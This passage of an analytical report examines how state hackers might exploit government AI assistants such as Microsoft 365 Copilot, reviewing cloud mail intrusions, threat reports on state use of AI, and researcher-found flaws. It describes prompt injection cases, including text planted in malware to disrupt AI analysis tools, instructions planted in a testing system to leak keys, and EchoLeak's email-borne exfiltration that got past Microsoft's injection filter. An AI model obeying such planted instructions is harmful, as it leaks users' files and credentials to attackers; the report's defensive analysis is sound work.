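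The changes cut the number of possible file pairs by a larger share than the number of files. A set of *n* files contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so reducing 40,000 files to 8,020, a fall of 80%, reduces the pairs from about 800 million to about 32 million, a fall of 96%. Nearly all of those pairs reveal nothing, so the drop in pairs is only a crude measure of how much less a thief might learn. But removing a block of irrelevant files is worthwhile, even if each one looks harmless, because it leaves a thief far fewer ways to combine files.

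Two decisions removed access to 31,980 files. Real offices may have similar opportunities, because, as Bhatt and colleagues note, a few sets of permissions often govern many documents. The benefit also extends beyond one official. If the ministry has 2,000 staff, an intruder could previously reach the finished projects from any of their accounts, but would now need one of the few that still have full access.

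A file count gives a canteen menu the same weight as a draft negotiating position, so the ministry should count its sensitive files separately. For example, if 400 of the 40,000 files contain CUI, with 300 in the finished projects and 100 in the team site, the changes remove about three-quarters of the sensitive exposure. If 100 are in the finished projects and 300 in the team site, the changes remove only about a quarter, although total exposure still falls by 80%.

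Neither change affects the official's mailbox, which still holds copies of project files that colleagues sent as attachments and the history of questions to the assistant. The ministry can reduce that exposure only by keeping less, which would also leave its investigators with less to read after a break-in.

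## State break-ins at government cloud and data systems

Copilot draws its answers from the mail and files in a tenant, and hackers working for foreign governments were stealing such mail and files before federal agencies could buy Copilot. Victims and investigators have published enough to show whose mail the hackers wanted, how long they stayed and who noticed the break-ins. The evidence is strongest for a theft in 2023, which an official board investigated for months, and weakest for the breaches of autumn 2026, where most of what is public comes from anonymous officials.

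### The 2023 theft of officials' mail

In May and June 2023 hackers read the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted mail service. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of US officials and private-sector experts that investigated at the request of the Secretary of Homeland Security. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, Congressman Don Bacon and Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's senior official for East Asia. The hackers had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They also accessed the mail of four foreign government bodies and three think tanks, and took an unknown number of emails from British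 organisations.

When someone signs in to a Microsoft service, the company's identity system issues a token, a digitally signed pass that other services accept as proof of who the person is. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts, which let them forge tokens. Because of a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens, the forged ones also worked for government and company email. The hackers could get into essentially any Exchange Online account in the world without stealing a password or tricking the account's owner. Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June 2023.

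The group could have taken far more than it did. Microsoft thinks it held back to avoid discovery, and the board thinks it also prioritized valuable and urgent targets. State Department investigators soon realized that the targeted accounts belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. They found six accounts by 19 June, six more within days and one later. The same key could have opened other Microsoft cloud applications, but Microsoft is confident from its logs that the group used it only for mail. Almost as soon as the key stopped working, Microsoft saw the group sending phishing messages to try to regain access to the same mailboxes.

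The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft. Its security staff had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications opening the department's mailboxes with the usual pattern. On 16 June the rule raised several alerts. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated and called Microsoft.

The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for its premium audit service, which few if any of the other victims had bought. A week later, Microsoft told the Commerce Department that the department was also a victim. Microsoft could switch the log on but could not recover past entries. It first dated the theft from Commerce to 21 June, then provided logs that showed access from 6 June. British victims did not have the log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security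 Centre had trouble checking what Microsoft told it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later recreated the theft, apart from the forged pass, and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and describes it as based in China, with methods consistent with espionage. Microsoft expresses "high confidence" only that Storm-0558 is a separate group and not part of another Chinese one. The board describes the group as "assessed to be affiliated with the People's Republic of China" without giving a level of confidence. The FBI and CISA judged the campaign consistent with a highly sophisticated state actor. Google linked at least one entity tied to the group to the hackers who broke into Google and dozens of other companies in 2009. The attribution is strong even without a formal confidence level,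 because the group's targets, history and infrastructure all point towards the Chinese state.

The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a manual replacement caused a major outage, and it had no alarm to warn staff that an old key still worked. It investigated 46 possible explanations for the theft of the key and in September 2023 published the one it considered most probable. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence for that explanation, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key, or whether they had taken others. The board recommended that cloud providers include basic audit logs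 at no extra charge, and that Microsoft's leaders consider putting security improvements ahead of new features.

### Microsoft's own mail, and SharePoint servers

The board also based its criticism on a separate intrusion, which it did not investigate. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for another state had got into highly sensitive corporate email accounts, source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft attributed the break-in to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments identify as part of Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft said the hackers first searched for information about Midnight Blizzard itself. They also took correspondence between Microsoft and federal agencies, so in April 2024 CISA ordered the agencies to check the stolen messages and replace any passwords or other credentials in them. An agency can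 therefore lose information through its supplier's email accounts even when its own tenant is secure.

In July 2025 hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint Server, the version of Microsoft's document-sharing software that customers run on their own machines. Microsoft attributed some of the attacks to two Chinese state groups, Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, and judged with moderate confidence that a third group, Storm-2603, was based in China. The victims included the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The department reported little damage, which it attributed partly to its wide use of Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft released fixes for the server software. SharePoint Online, the cloud version that Copilot searches, did not have the flaws.

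The 2023 and 2025 attacks do not show whether a department is safer in the cloud. A department that had moved its files to Microsoft's cloud avoided the 2025 attacks, but in 2023 attackers could have used the stolen key to read its mail. A single failure at a cloud supplier can expose every customer at once, while flaws in customers' own servers expose those who are slow to fix them.

### Long stays inside Microsoft 365

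Some groups have spent a year or more inside a network, compared with the weeks Storm-0558 had in its victims' mailboxes. In June 2026 the security company Volexity published an account of a Chinese espionage group it calls VerdantBamboo. According to The Hacker News (2026), Volexity found the intrusion in September 2025, at least 18 months after the hackers first got in. Volexity did not name the victim, which may not be a government body. The hackers used stolen credentials to enter the victim's Microsoft 365 environment, and Volexity thinks they routed their connections through the victim's own network to look ordinary and satisfy its sign-in rules. They may have spent much less than 18 months in Microsoft 365, because that figure counts from the first compromise.

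After the victim's first clean-up, the group returned with stolen administrator credentials. Volexity then found that the group had also broken into the company that managed the victim's computers, and believes the group got in that way. In March 2026, Egnyte fixed the flaw in its storage software that the hackers had exploited.

Google tracks an overlapping group, and its investigators had described the group's wider campaign in September 2025 in *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025). They report that intruders who used the BRICKSTORM malware went unnoticed for 393 days on average. The victims included law firms, software companies and outsourcing firms, which hold information about many clients. The intruders wanted the mail of key individuals. Some were developers and system administrators, whose mail could help with further break-ins, and others worked on matters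 that concern China's economic and espionage interests. To read the mail, the intruders used applications that had permission to open any mailbox in the organisation.

In many of these cases, the logs from the time of the first break-in had expired before investigators arrived. A department could lose its record of an assistant's use in the same way, since Copilot keeps audit entries for 180 days by default, less than half the length of a 393-day intrusion.

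In December 2025, the NSA (2025), CISA and Canada's cyber security centre officially attributed a broad campaign using BRICKSTORM malware to hackers sponsored by the Chinese state. CISA (2025) had analysed 11 samples of the malware from victim organisations. The agencies said the hackers were specifically targeting government and information technology, but CISA officials would not tell reporters explicitly whether federal agencies were affected, according to The Record. The public therefore does not know how often the hackers succeeded in breaking into government systems.

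In March 2025 the US Justice Department unsealed charges against 12 Chinese nationals over an espionage campaign that, it alleges, included several attacks on US government agencies. CyberScoop reported that two of the defendants were alleged members of Silk Typhoon. Some analysts use that name for the group behind BRICKSTORM, but Google does not consider them the same group, so the charges should not count as further evidence about the BRICKSTORM cases.

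### Artex and the campaigns that use it

In 2026 some hackers began to work much faster, many of them using Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer released that summer for cyberdefence. Artex automates penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points. Its AI agents take over steps that once needed a person, and hackers soon adapted it for real attacks. Constantin (2026) explains in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* that Artex typically tries large numbers of attacks on known flaws that the target has not yet fixed. Organisations that install security updates promptly therefore remove many of the flaws it looks for.

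The FBI noted in a November advisory that Artex has no AI model of its own and uses outside ones. The developer took the public code down in October, but the FBI said copies and modified versions were still circulating. Joe Lin, who runs Twenty, a US company that develops offensive cyber tools, thinks hackers who use such tools gain speed but give up stealth and depth.

The security company CrowdStrike published the most detailed figures, on a Chinese state-backed group it calls Vapor Panda. Kapko (2026) reports in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* that the group had targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries since 17 October, and compromised about 140 of them in 11 days. The group ran Artex, an agentic AI penetration-testing tool, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike has seen Artex run more than 1,500 commands an hour, while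 hackers typing by hand seldom ran more than 40.

The figure of 140 covers confirmed compromises and cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that the hackers got in. The list of organisations includes foreign ministries, the offices of a European country's president and prime minister, defence and intelligence agencies, and 19 US-based organisations in fields such as semiconductors and nuclear energy. It mixes targets with confirmed victims, so a reader cannot tell whether the hackers got into the prime minister's office or only tried. Kapko does not report how much the group stole. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike described hackers leaving behind a small program that lets them return, but that is not itself a theft of mail.

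Other groups also use Artex, including, according to Microsoft, the state-aligned Chinese group Salt Typhoon. Microsoft attributed a separate set of Artex attacks in October, including one on customers of the software company ConnectWise, to a group it calls Storm-0940. CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* describes an unknown actor's use of Artex to steal data from South Korean financial organisations. Traces of Artex in a network are therefore weak evidence of who was there, since anyone with a copy could have left them.

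### The breaches of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026 the New York Times reported that hackers had broken into a system that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, use to analyse open-source intelligence. The Straits Times also ran the story, as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). People familiar with the breach said it was unclear what information the hackers had obtained, but that classified material was not at risk. A source told Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, that the hack did not involve classified networks. In DiMolfetta's *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (2026), one person confirmed the breach and another said the agencies had resolved the disruption.

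Two other breaches came to light the week before. CNN reported that hackers had got into the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that local, state and federal police use to share information about criminal suspects. President Trump appeared to confirm it on 21 November, telling Fox News, "I will say that it's not good". The Agriculture Department also discovered an incident, which took some of its internal applications offline.

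On 4 December the Times returned to the story, after officials had become more confident about who was responsible.

| System | What officials and others have said about the harm | Link to China, as officials described it by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source intelligence system (CIA, ODNI, NGA) | Exposed unclassified information; no disruption to critical capabilities | "Quite confident" that China-affiliated hackers broke in |
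| FBI's National Crime Information Center | The FBI is investigating; ODNI's director said it was dealing with the incident "in the ordinary course" | Likely, according to some officials and experts |
| Agriculture Department | Some internal applications went offline | Likely, according to some officials and experts |

The phrase "quite confident" comes from unnamed officials, as reported in Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which retells the Times story. It does not correspond to any of the formal confidence levels that intelligence analysts use. Ten days earlier, investigators did not know who was responsible, and two people familiar with the case said only that early signs, including the use of Artex, suggested China. Other hackers also use Artex, so the attribution is stronger if officials have evidence beyond the tool. Some such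 evidence may have come from SpyCloud, a Texas security firm. According to Constantin, SpyCloud shared with the Times its research on a server the hackers appeared to have rented. Reuters could not independently verify the Times report, and China has routinely denied such accusations.

Some headlines make the breaches seem worse than officials described. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, a Reuters story, ran under a headline about "classified CIA, FBI systems", but its text mentions only "sensitive networks". The officials and other sources who described the intelligence system to reporters called it unclassified.

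An unclassified system can still hold revealing data sets that agencies buy from commercial vendors. Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks that an adversary would gain most from seeing what analysts search for and which topics they track, which would show American priorities and blind spots. He added that such networks are hard to protect because analysts need the public internet to do this work.

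No published report shows that the hackers reached an assistant. Officials have not named the breached system, so it is unclear whether it was Osiris, the CIA's assistant for open-source material. The hackers might have seen every query analysts had typed, or only a collection of news articles and satellite images.

Even less is public about the other two breaches. A foreign service could use the FBI's database to find out whether American police were looking for one of its people, but the FBI has not said what the hackers saw. The Times reported on 4 December that the significance of all the breaches was unclear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had said on television in November that breaches were frequent and there was no cause for alarm. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026), the officials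 and specialists who spoke to the Times were more worried and largely saw the breaches as an early sign of a fast-growing threat, with AI helping both criminals and intelligence agencies to attack.

### Whether an assistant would have helped

The 2023 theft is the best evidence of what a foreign intelligence service wants, because the hackers could open almost any mailbox and chose those of people preparing a diplomatic visit. An assistant connected to those mailboxes could have answered questions about the visit directly. The hackers in the BRICKSTORM cases also looked for the mail of particular people.

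The motives behind the autumn 2026 breaches are harder to judge. A campaign with Artex costs very little per target, as Meyers pointed out, so hackers may have entered an agency's network because it had an unfixed flaw, not because they wanted something specific from it. Meyers thinks Vapor Panda chose targets in sectors and regions that Beijing considers important, but intent is much harder to infer from a list of 200 organisations than from a list of 13 mailboxes at the State Department.

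None of these accounts describes an intruder querying a victim's AI assistant. The 2023 hackers could not have used Copilot at the State or Commerce Departments because Microsoft did not offer it in any of its US government clouds until December 2024. In the later cases, hackers may not have tried this, victims may not have noticed it, or officials may have chosen not to publish it.

Hackers would have less reason to use Copilot if they already controlled an application with permission to open every mailbox, because Copilot can open only what one user can open. A hacker who controls one account and wants information on one subject would gain more, because retrieval finds passages on a given subject among thousands of documents. Storm-0558 was in that position in 2021. It had got into Microsoft's corporate network through a single engineer's account, and it looked through SharePoint documents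 for information on how the company manages its cloud and its users' identities.

Hackers may also have collected records from assistants without meaning to. Copilot stores an official's questions and its answers in the official's mailbox, so a group that copies a whole mailbox may get them too, depending on how it copies the mail. A break-in recorded as email theft could therefore also have exposed months of an official's questions. The Copilot audit log might not show this, because nobody used Copilot to read the questions.

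If an intruder questioned the assistant, the audit log should show it for as long as the department keeps the entries, but someone would still have to notice. The State Department caught the 2023 theft because it had paid for the right log and written a rule to watch it, and its analysts did not dismiss the alerts as another false alarm. A department could write a similar rule for its assistant, such as one that flags when an account is suddenly used to ask about subjects outside its owner's work.

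## What threat reports say about state actors and AI systems

The accounts of break-ins at government systems do not describe anyone querying an official's AI assistant, but such a case could also appear in the threat reports that AI developers, cloud companies and security firms publish about hackers they have caught or tracked. Many reports from 2025 and 2026 involve both a state actor and an AI system, and in nearly all of them the hackers used AI for their own work. In one case hackers took over the victim's AI tool, but the victim was a company, not a government.

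| What the hackers did | Published cases linked to a state | Nearest the cases come to a government's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI as a tool | More than ten | Hackers used a chatbot to organise mail they had stolen from government bodies |
| Targeted AI companies or AI policy experts | One phishing campaign | Hackers wanted the experts' logins |
| Stole keys, accounts or tokens for AI services | None for an AI service itself | Hackers stole Microsoft 365 tokens, which may also open Copilot |
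| Attacked or used the victim's own AI | One theft, and one attempt to disrupt malware analysts' tools | No government's assistant |

These counts include only cases that the publisher linked to a state. They are minimums, because security companies publish a great many reports.

### State actors using AI for their own work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into trying to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025),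 people chose the targets and the attempts succeeded in a small number of cases.

Ten months later, Anthropic published a Russian case. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a group that targeted more than 20 ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic calls its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that links the hackers to Midnight Blizzard, the Russian foreign intelligence group that broke into Microsoft's corporate mail. One of the hackers spoke Russian, and their targets and methods fitted Russian state espionage. Anthropic gave no level of confidence, so this attribution is more cautious than the one for the Chinese group. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*,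 adds that Microsoft had linked the part of the campaign that went through hotel Wi-Fi providers to a branch of Midnight Blizzard.

Anthropic's count of more than 20 targeted organisations includes some that appeared only in the hackers' plans, but some press coverage treated all of them as victims. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026), for example, said that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. The confirmed thefts include mail from at least eight organisations, among them a national prosecutor's office, a military education institute and a regional intergovernmental body. The hackers also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government technology authority, and the full development kit for a drone's vision system.

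The hackers, who probably work for an intelligence service, used Claude to extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, including government mail exported in bulk. This supports the view that spies who can copy the data and sort it with an AI they control have little need of the victim's assistant. Anthropic's account of the case does not mention anyone questioning a victim's Copilot. Anthropic could see more than most outsiders because Claude ran some of the commands on victims' systems, but it would not have seen what the hackers typed elsewhere.

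The same report describes Chinese-speaking hackers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Anthropic calls their work espionage but does not name an agency behind it. Two of the hackers were undergraduates, one of whom was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. The group retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also ran 13 AI agents on a schedule to download public material, including American military doctrine and government contract postings, and used another program to summarise and score the material in the style of an intelligence report. Huo and Wang recommended patient collection from open sources in 1991, when people had to read all the material themselves.

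Some governments use the same models to watch people. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's report, describes a single religious affairs intelligence office in China that had replaced "many teams of analysts" and used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Chinese officials also had Claude judge how politically sensitive social media posts were and pick out people for what they called "control". A foreign intelligence service would want to search a ministry's mail in a similar way, to find the few people who matter among a mass of messages.

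Google publishes its findings roughly every quarter and has more kinds of evidence than Anthropic. The May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, draws on use of Google's Gemini models, the company's own research, and investigations by Mandiant, its incident response company. It reports that hackers mostly use language models as other people do, for research and troubleshooting. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform.

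Google also saw hackers ask models to draw up detailed staff hierarchies for large companies, especially for finance, internal security and human resources. This helps them write convincing emails to the right people. An organisation's own assistant can draw up such a hierarchy from internal mail and meetings, rather than inferring it from public sources as a public chatbot must.

The November 2026 edition drew attention for an attack in which Google's analysts believe AI ran every stage with no person involved, as Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The analysts did not name a group or a state. The attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian-language comments in the code, which do not show whom the hackers worked for. The data the hackers had stored pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites,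 which are unlikely priorities for an intelligence service.

Among the state cases in that edition, Google described a Chinese group building an automated attack system, probably for espionage, and hackers using freely available attack tools against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers were using AI to analyse stolen information, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

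On 29 October 2026, Microsoft reported in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* that North Korean hackers were using AI more, though some groups had adopted it further than others. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all threat actors now use it in some capacity. If he is right, the number of published cases of hackers using AI mostly reflects how much companies choose to disclose.

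### AI companies and AI policy experts as targets

On 1 October 2026 the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign by a group aligned with China. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the hackers pretended to be an Anthropic employee and a former White House official to trick AI policy experts into giving up their logins. They wanted insight into American strategy and regulation, according to *State-linked actor targets US AI policy experts in credential phishing campaigns* (Jones, 2026). A foreign service can therefore look for a government's plans in the accounts of people who advise it or write to it, and those people may have weaker protection than an official. The campaign used AI policy as a subject and as bait, but the hackers were not after an AI system.

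On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models remain vulnerable to sophisticated attacks by Chinese and other state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put the leading laboratories at or just below level 3 on the RAND Corporation's five-level security scale. That rating is a judgement of how well the companies could withstand an attack, not evidence that one occurred. Reuters, whose story The Jerusalem Post carried, could not verify the Financial Times report. Reuters also quoted the security company CrowdStrike, which said in June that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the previous year.

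A break-in that reached customers' stored conversations, or the systems that run the assistant, would be more serious for governments than the theft of a model. Stealing a model would not in itself give a spy any of a ministry's files, since the facts in an assistant's answers come from the ministry's own records. State hackers already attack technology suppliers often. IT companies received 26% of the notices that Microsoft sends to customers targeted by state hackers, and government received 12% (Microsoft, 2025).

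Many attempts to obtain models are commercial. Anthropic accuses seven laboratories based in China of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers without permission. Operators affiliated with Alibaba ran the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, seeking Claude's abilities rather than customers' documents. Otto reports that at the campaign's peak they exchanged nearly 3 million messages a day with Claude through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

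Criminals have also attacked AI companies. A Russian-speaking group that used to target hotel-booking and financial companies attacked about 30 AI suppliers in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to obtain a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt failed. Anthropic describes the group as financially motivated and says the attackers never got into Anthropic's own systems.

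### Stolen keys, accounts and tokens

Hackers can steal several kinds of access to AI, some much more useful to a spy than others. A stolen API key lets the thief send requests to a model at the owner's expense, but it does not normally give access to the owner's mail. An account on a chat service usually holds the user's past conversations and any uploaded files. A sign-in token for an office suite is the most useful, because it can open the user's mail and files and, if the user has a licence, the assistant that searches them.

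In most of the publicly reported thefts, criminals or activists stole API keys. Anthropic found hackers linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters using one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks entirely on stolen keys. Thieves can sell the keys or use them for their own work, and the activity appears to come from the legitimate owner. Another group sold what it claimed was cheap access to Claude, sent customers' requests to a different model, and stole their Anthropic logins. Anthropic says the hackers took the keys from its customers, not from its own systems.

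Similar thefts go back to at least 2024. That July, Microsoft uncovered a network it calls Storm-2139, which used stolen keys to get around safety measures on services including Azure OpenAI. The case did not involve espionage. The network's members made and sold tools for producing abusive images, including sexually explicit ones and fake pictures of celebrities. Microsoft sued in December 2024, named the main developers in February 2025 and referred the case to police in the United States and Europe.

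Google describes two Chinese groups that wanted large numbers of AI accounts. One tried to use a program that automatically registers paid accounts and immediately cancels them. The other, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used tools to pool accounts from several AI companies. Google does not say that either group stole the accounts. A state group that only wants to use a model may find it easier to get its own accounts than to steal a ministry's, and it can do so without alerting the ministry.

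The group that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard stole Microsoft 365 tokens from diplomatic and government staff, and used automated tools to register its own devices with victims' organisations so that it could keep its access. Of the thefts in the reports, these come closest to reaching a government's AI assistant, although the reports do not describe them as thefts of AI access. If any of those officials had Copilot, the hackers could probably have questioned it under the official's name, unless the department's sign-in rules stopped them. Anthropic does not say whether any of the victims had a Copilot licence.

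After breaking into one software supplier, criminal hackers linked to ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft sign-in tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. At that speed, a thief could not question each AI assistant by hand and would probably copy the data and sort it later.

### The victim's own AI

In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed a North Korean group, TraderTraitor. According to Futurism's coverage of Binance's investigation, the hackers spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element, since the hackers could have done everything else without AI.

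The attack on Binance is the only published case in which a government has blamed a state actor for turning a victim's AI tool against the victim. It shows that at least one state actor is willing to try this, and North Korean hackers also spy on governments. But the thieves wanted money, and a tool at a cryptocurrency exchange may be able to do things that a ministry's assistant cannot. The case becomes more relevant to government networks as departments give their agents power to change records or send messages.

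The Hacker News' *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (2026) describes a more limited attempt by UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia. The group planted text in malware to interfere with AI tools that analysts use to examine code. This was prompt injection aimed at defenders' software. Success would have made the malware harder to analyse, but would not have given the group access to anyone's email.

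Criminals have gone further with prompt injection. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI suppliers planted instructions in one supplier's automated testing system, which revealed its stored login credentials, including the supplier's keys to several companies' models. Anthropic describes others who used prompt injection to get keys from companies that resell access to models. A state service could do the same, so the lack of published state cases of this kind is not evidence that states can't use the method.

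Other reports describe similar intrusions in which hackers stole computing power. Ticong (2026), in *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI in Breached Clouds*, reports that hackers linked to China ran AI inside victims' cloud systems, which let them use the victims' computers and made outsiders less likely to notice. SecurityBrief describes an intruder who switched on a victim's enterprise AI services and requested more graphics processors to keep unauthorised work running. Neither account says that the hackers questioned an assistant about the victim's documents.

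*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that Alibaba's cloud service had been sending AI agents requests for local data and for their operating instructions. Alibaba described this as a measure against abuse and said it would stop. The case involves a company rather than a state, but it shows that a foreign supplier can send such requests to other people's agents in the course of ordinary business. An official's agent that used the service might have received them too.

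No published case involves a state actor attacking or questioning a government's own enterprise assistant. Google (2026) said in February that, over the previous few months, it had not seen direct attacks on advanced models or generative AI products by the persistent, skilled groups that usually work for states. During that period, Copilot had only just reached GCC High and GenAI.mil had only just opened. In May Google warned that intruders with access to an organisation's AI systems could use its models and tools to find and steal sensitive information at scale, but it gave no example.

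In one published case, a foreign company received material that a probable Chinese state employee had given to a chatbot. Anthropic says that two Chinese laboratories, Moonshot and DeepSeek, silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own. Otto reports that the material Anthropic received included surveillance footage of a tracked person, from a user who was probably affiliated with the People's Liberation Army. No break-in was needed, because the user had trusted a supplier that sent the requests abroad. The footage alone revealed who was under surveillance.

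### What the companies can see

Each company sees mainly what happens on its own systems. Anthropic can follow hackers closely while they use Claude, but not after they switch to another model. Some state hackers are already out of its sight. Vapor Panda ran Artex with a DeepSeek model, and the hackers who ran AI inside victims' clouds did not need an account that a model's developer could close. Google's September 2026 edition combined Mandiant's investigations, the tracking of known groups and detections on Google's own services, according to CyberInsider. This gives Google a wider view, but it still depends on victims who ask for help.

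The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it has found. Martin points out that the company did not say how much misuse it detects overall, so readers cannot tell whether the Russian group was one of three such groups or one of 300. David Agranovich, a former White House official who now works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such findings unless someone encourages or requires them to. He expected some coverage to blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated it.

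Incident response companies mostly see crime. Among the incidents that Microsoft's response team investigated for its 2025 report, 37% involved data theft and 33% extortion, while only 4% were motivated by espionage. Spies try to avoid detection, and victims who do not notice an intrusion do not call for help. This helps explain why the most detailed accounts of stolen AI keys and hijacked AI systems are about criminals.

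State operations are getting harder to distinguish from criminal ones. Investigators used to treat skilled work as a sign of a state, but Anthropic says sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind an operation, because AI lets a lone activist or a few students do work that once needed a team. Some cases that companies describe as criminal or leave unattributed may be the work of a state, and companies may also wrongly attribute some cases to states.

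Misuse of a ministry's assistant appears in the ministry's own logs, so Google would probably learn of it only if the ministry hired Mandiant before those logs expired. Microsoft runs Copilot and publishes threat reports, so it is best placed to find a case. Its 2025 report for policymakers says AI systems have become high-value targets and mentions prompt injection, but does not name a state that has attacked one. Many of the report's figures cover January to June 2025, before Copilot had reached either of the two more restricted government clouds.

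## What security researchers have shown in controlled tests

Security researchers attack commercial assistants to help their makers fix them, and publish much of what they find. Some look for a flaw in one product and report it to the company. Others run thousands of trials on a model and count how often it follows instructions planted in an email, file or web page.

### Flaws in Copilot and ChatGPT

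The security company Aim Security found the best-documented flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025. Anyone who could email an employee could have exploited it. If Copilot came across the email while answering an ordinary question from the employee, it could send information from the employee's mail and files to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could read whatever the employee could open. In an office that shared files far too widely, an outsider might have obtained documents that the employee had never seen.

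Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, and Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, a page in a vulnerability tracker, lists EchoLeak as a flaw in an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft could repair it for every customer at once, with nothing for them to install. For about four months, customers did not know they were exposed. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer. But EchoLeak got past the filter Microsoft had built to catch planted instructions, so a real attack might not have raised an alert.

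Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 on the industry's ten-point severity scale, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, counting only the loss of confidential information. That score assumes an attacker could not alter or disable anything, or cause harm outside the product. The scale allows no more than 7.5 for such a flaw, so Microsoft must have counted some wider harm. The difference matters little in espionage, where the aim is usually just to read the files.

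GCC was the only one of Microsoft's three government clouds that had Copilot before the fix, so some public bodies may have been using Copilot while it was vulnerable. GCC turns web search off by default, but that would not have blocked the email, because Copilot can read incoming mail without web search.

Two more flaws became public on 7 August 2025, both in Copilot's Business Chat. INCIBE scored them 8.2 (*CVE-2025-53787*, 2025) and 6.5 (*CVE-2025-53774*, 2025). According to STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025), which scores the first at 7.5, Microsoft rated that flaw critical and fixed it, and nobody is known to have exploited it. An attacker would have needed neither an account nor any action by a user. INCIBE's entries describe both flaws only as "information disclosure" and don't name the data an attacker could reach, so they are much weaker evidence than EchoLeak.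 Still, three such flaws in one product in two months make it unlikely that EchoLeak was an isolated case.

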